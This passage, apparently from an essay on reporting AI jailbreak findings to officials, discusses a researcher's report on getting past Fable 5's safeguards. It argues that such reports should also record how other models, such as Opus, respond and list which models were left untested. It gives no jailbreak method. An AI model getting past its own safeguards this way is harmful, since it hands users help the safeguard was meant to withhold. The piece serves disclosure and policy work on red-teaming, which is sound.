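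In her post for Luta Security, she wrote that Fable 5 refused the direct request, but she didn't say how Mythos and Opus, also Anthropic models, responded. If Opus answered directly, the report already contained evidence that an older, publicly available model would give similar help without a jailbreak. An official could have seen that in one line of a results table, but might easily have missed it in a report about getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

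The most important gap is the row on models not tested, which one sentence could fill. A finder in a hurry can mark other items "not yet known". Officials can then ask for the missing tests, or have CAISI run them, before deciding whether to act against one company or several.
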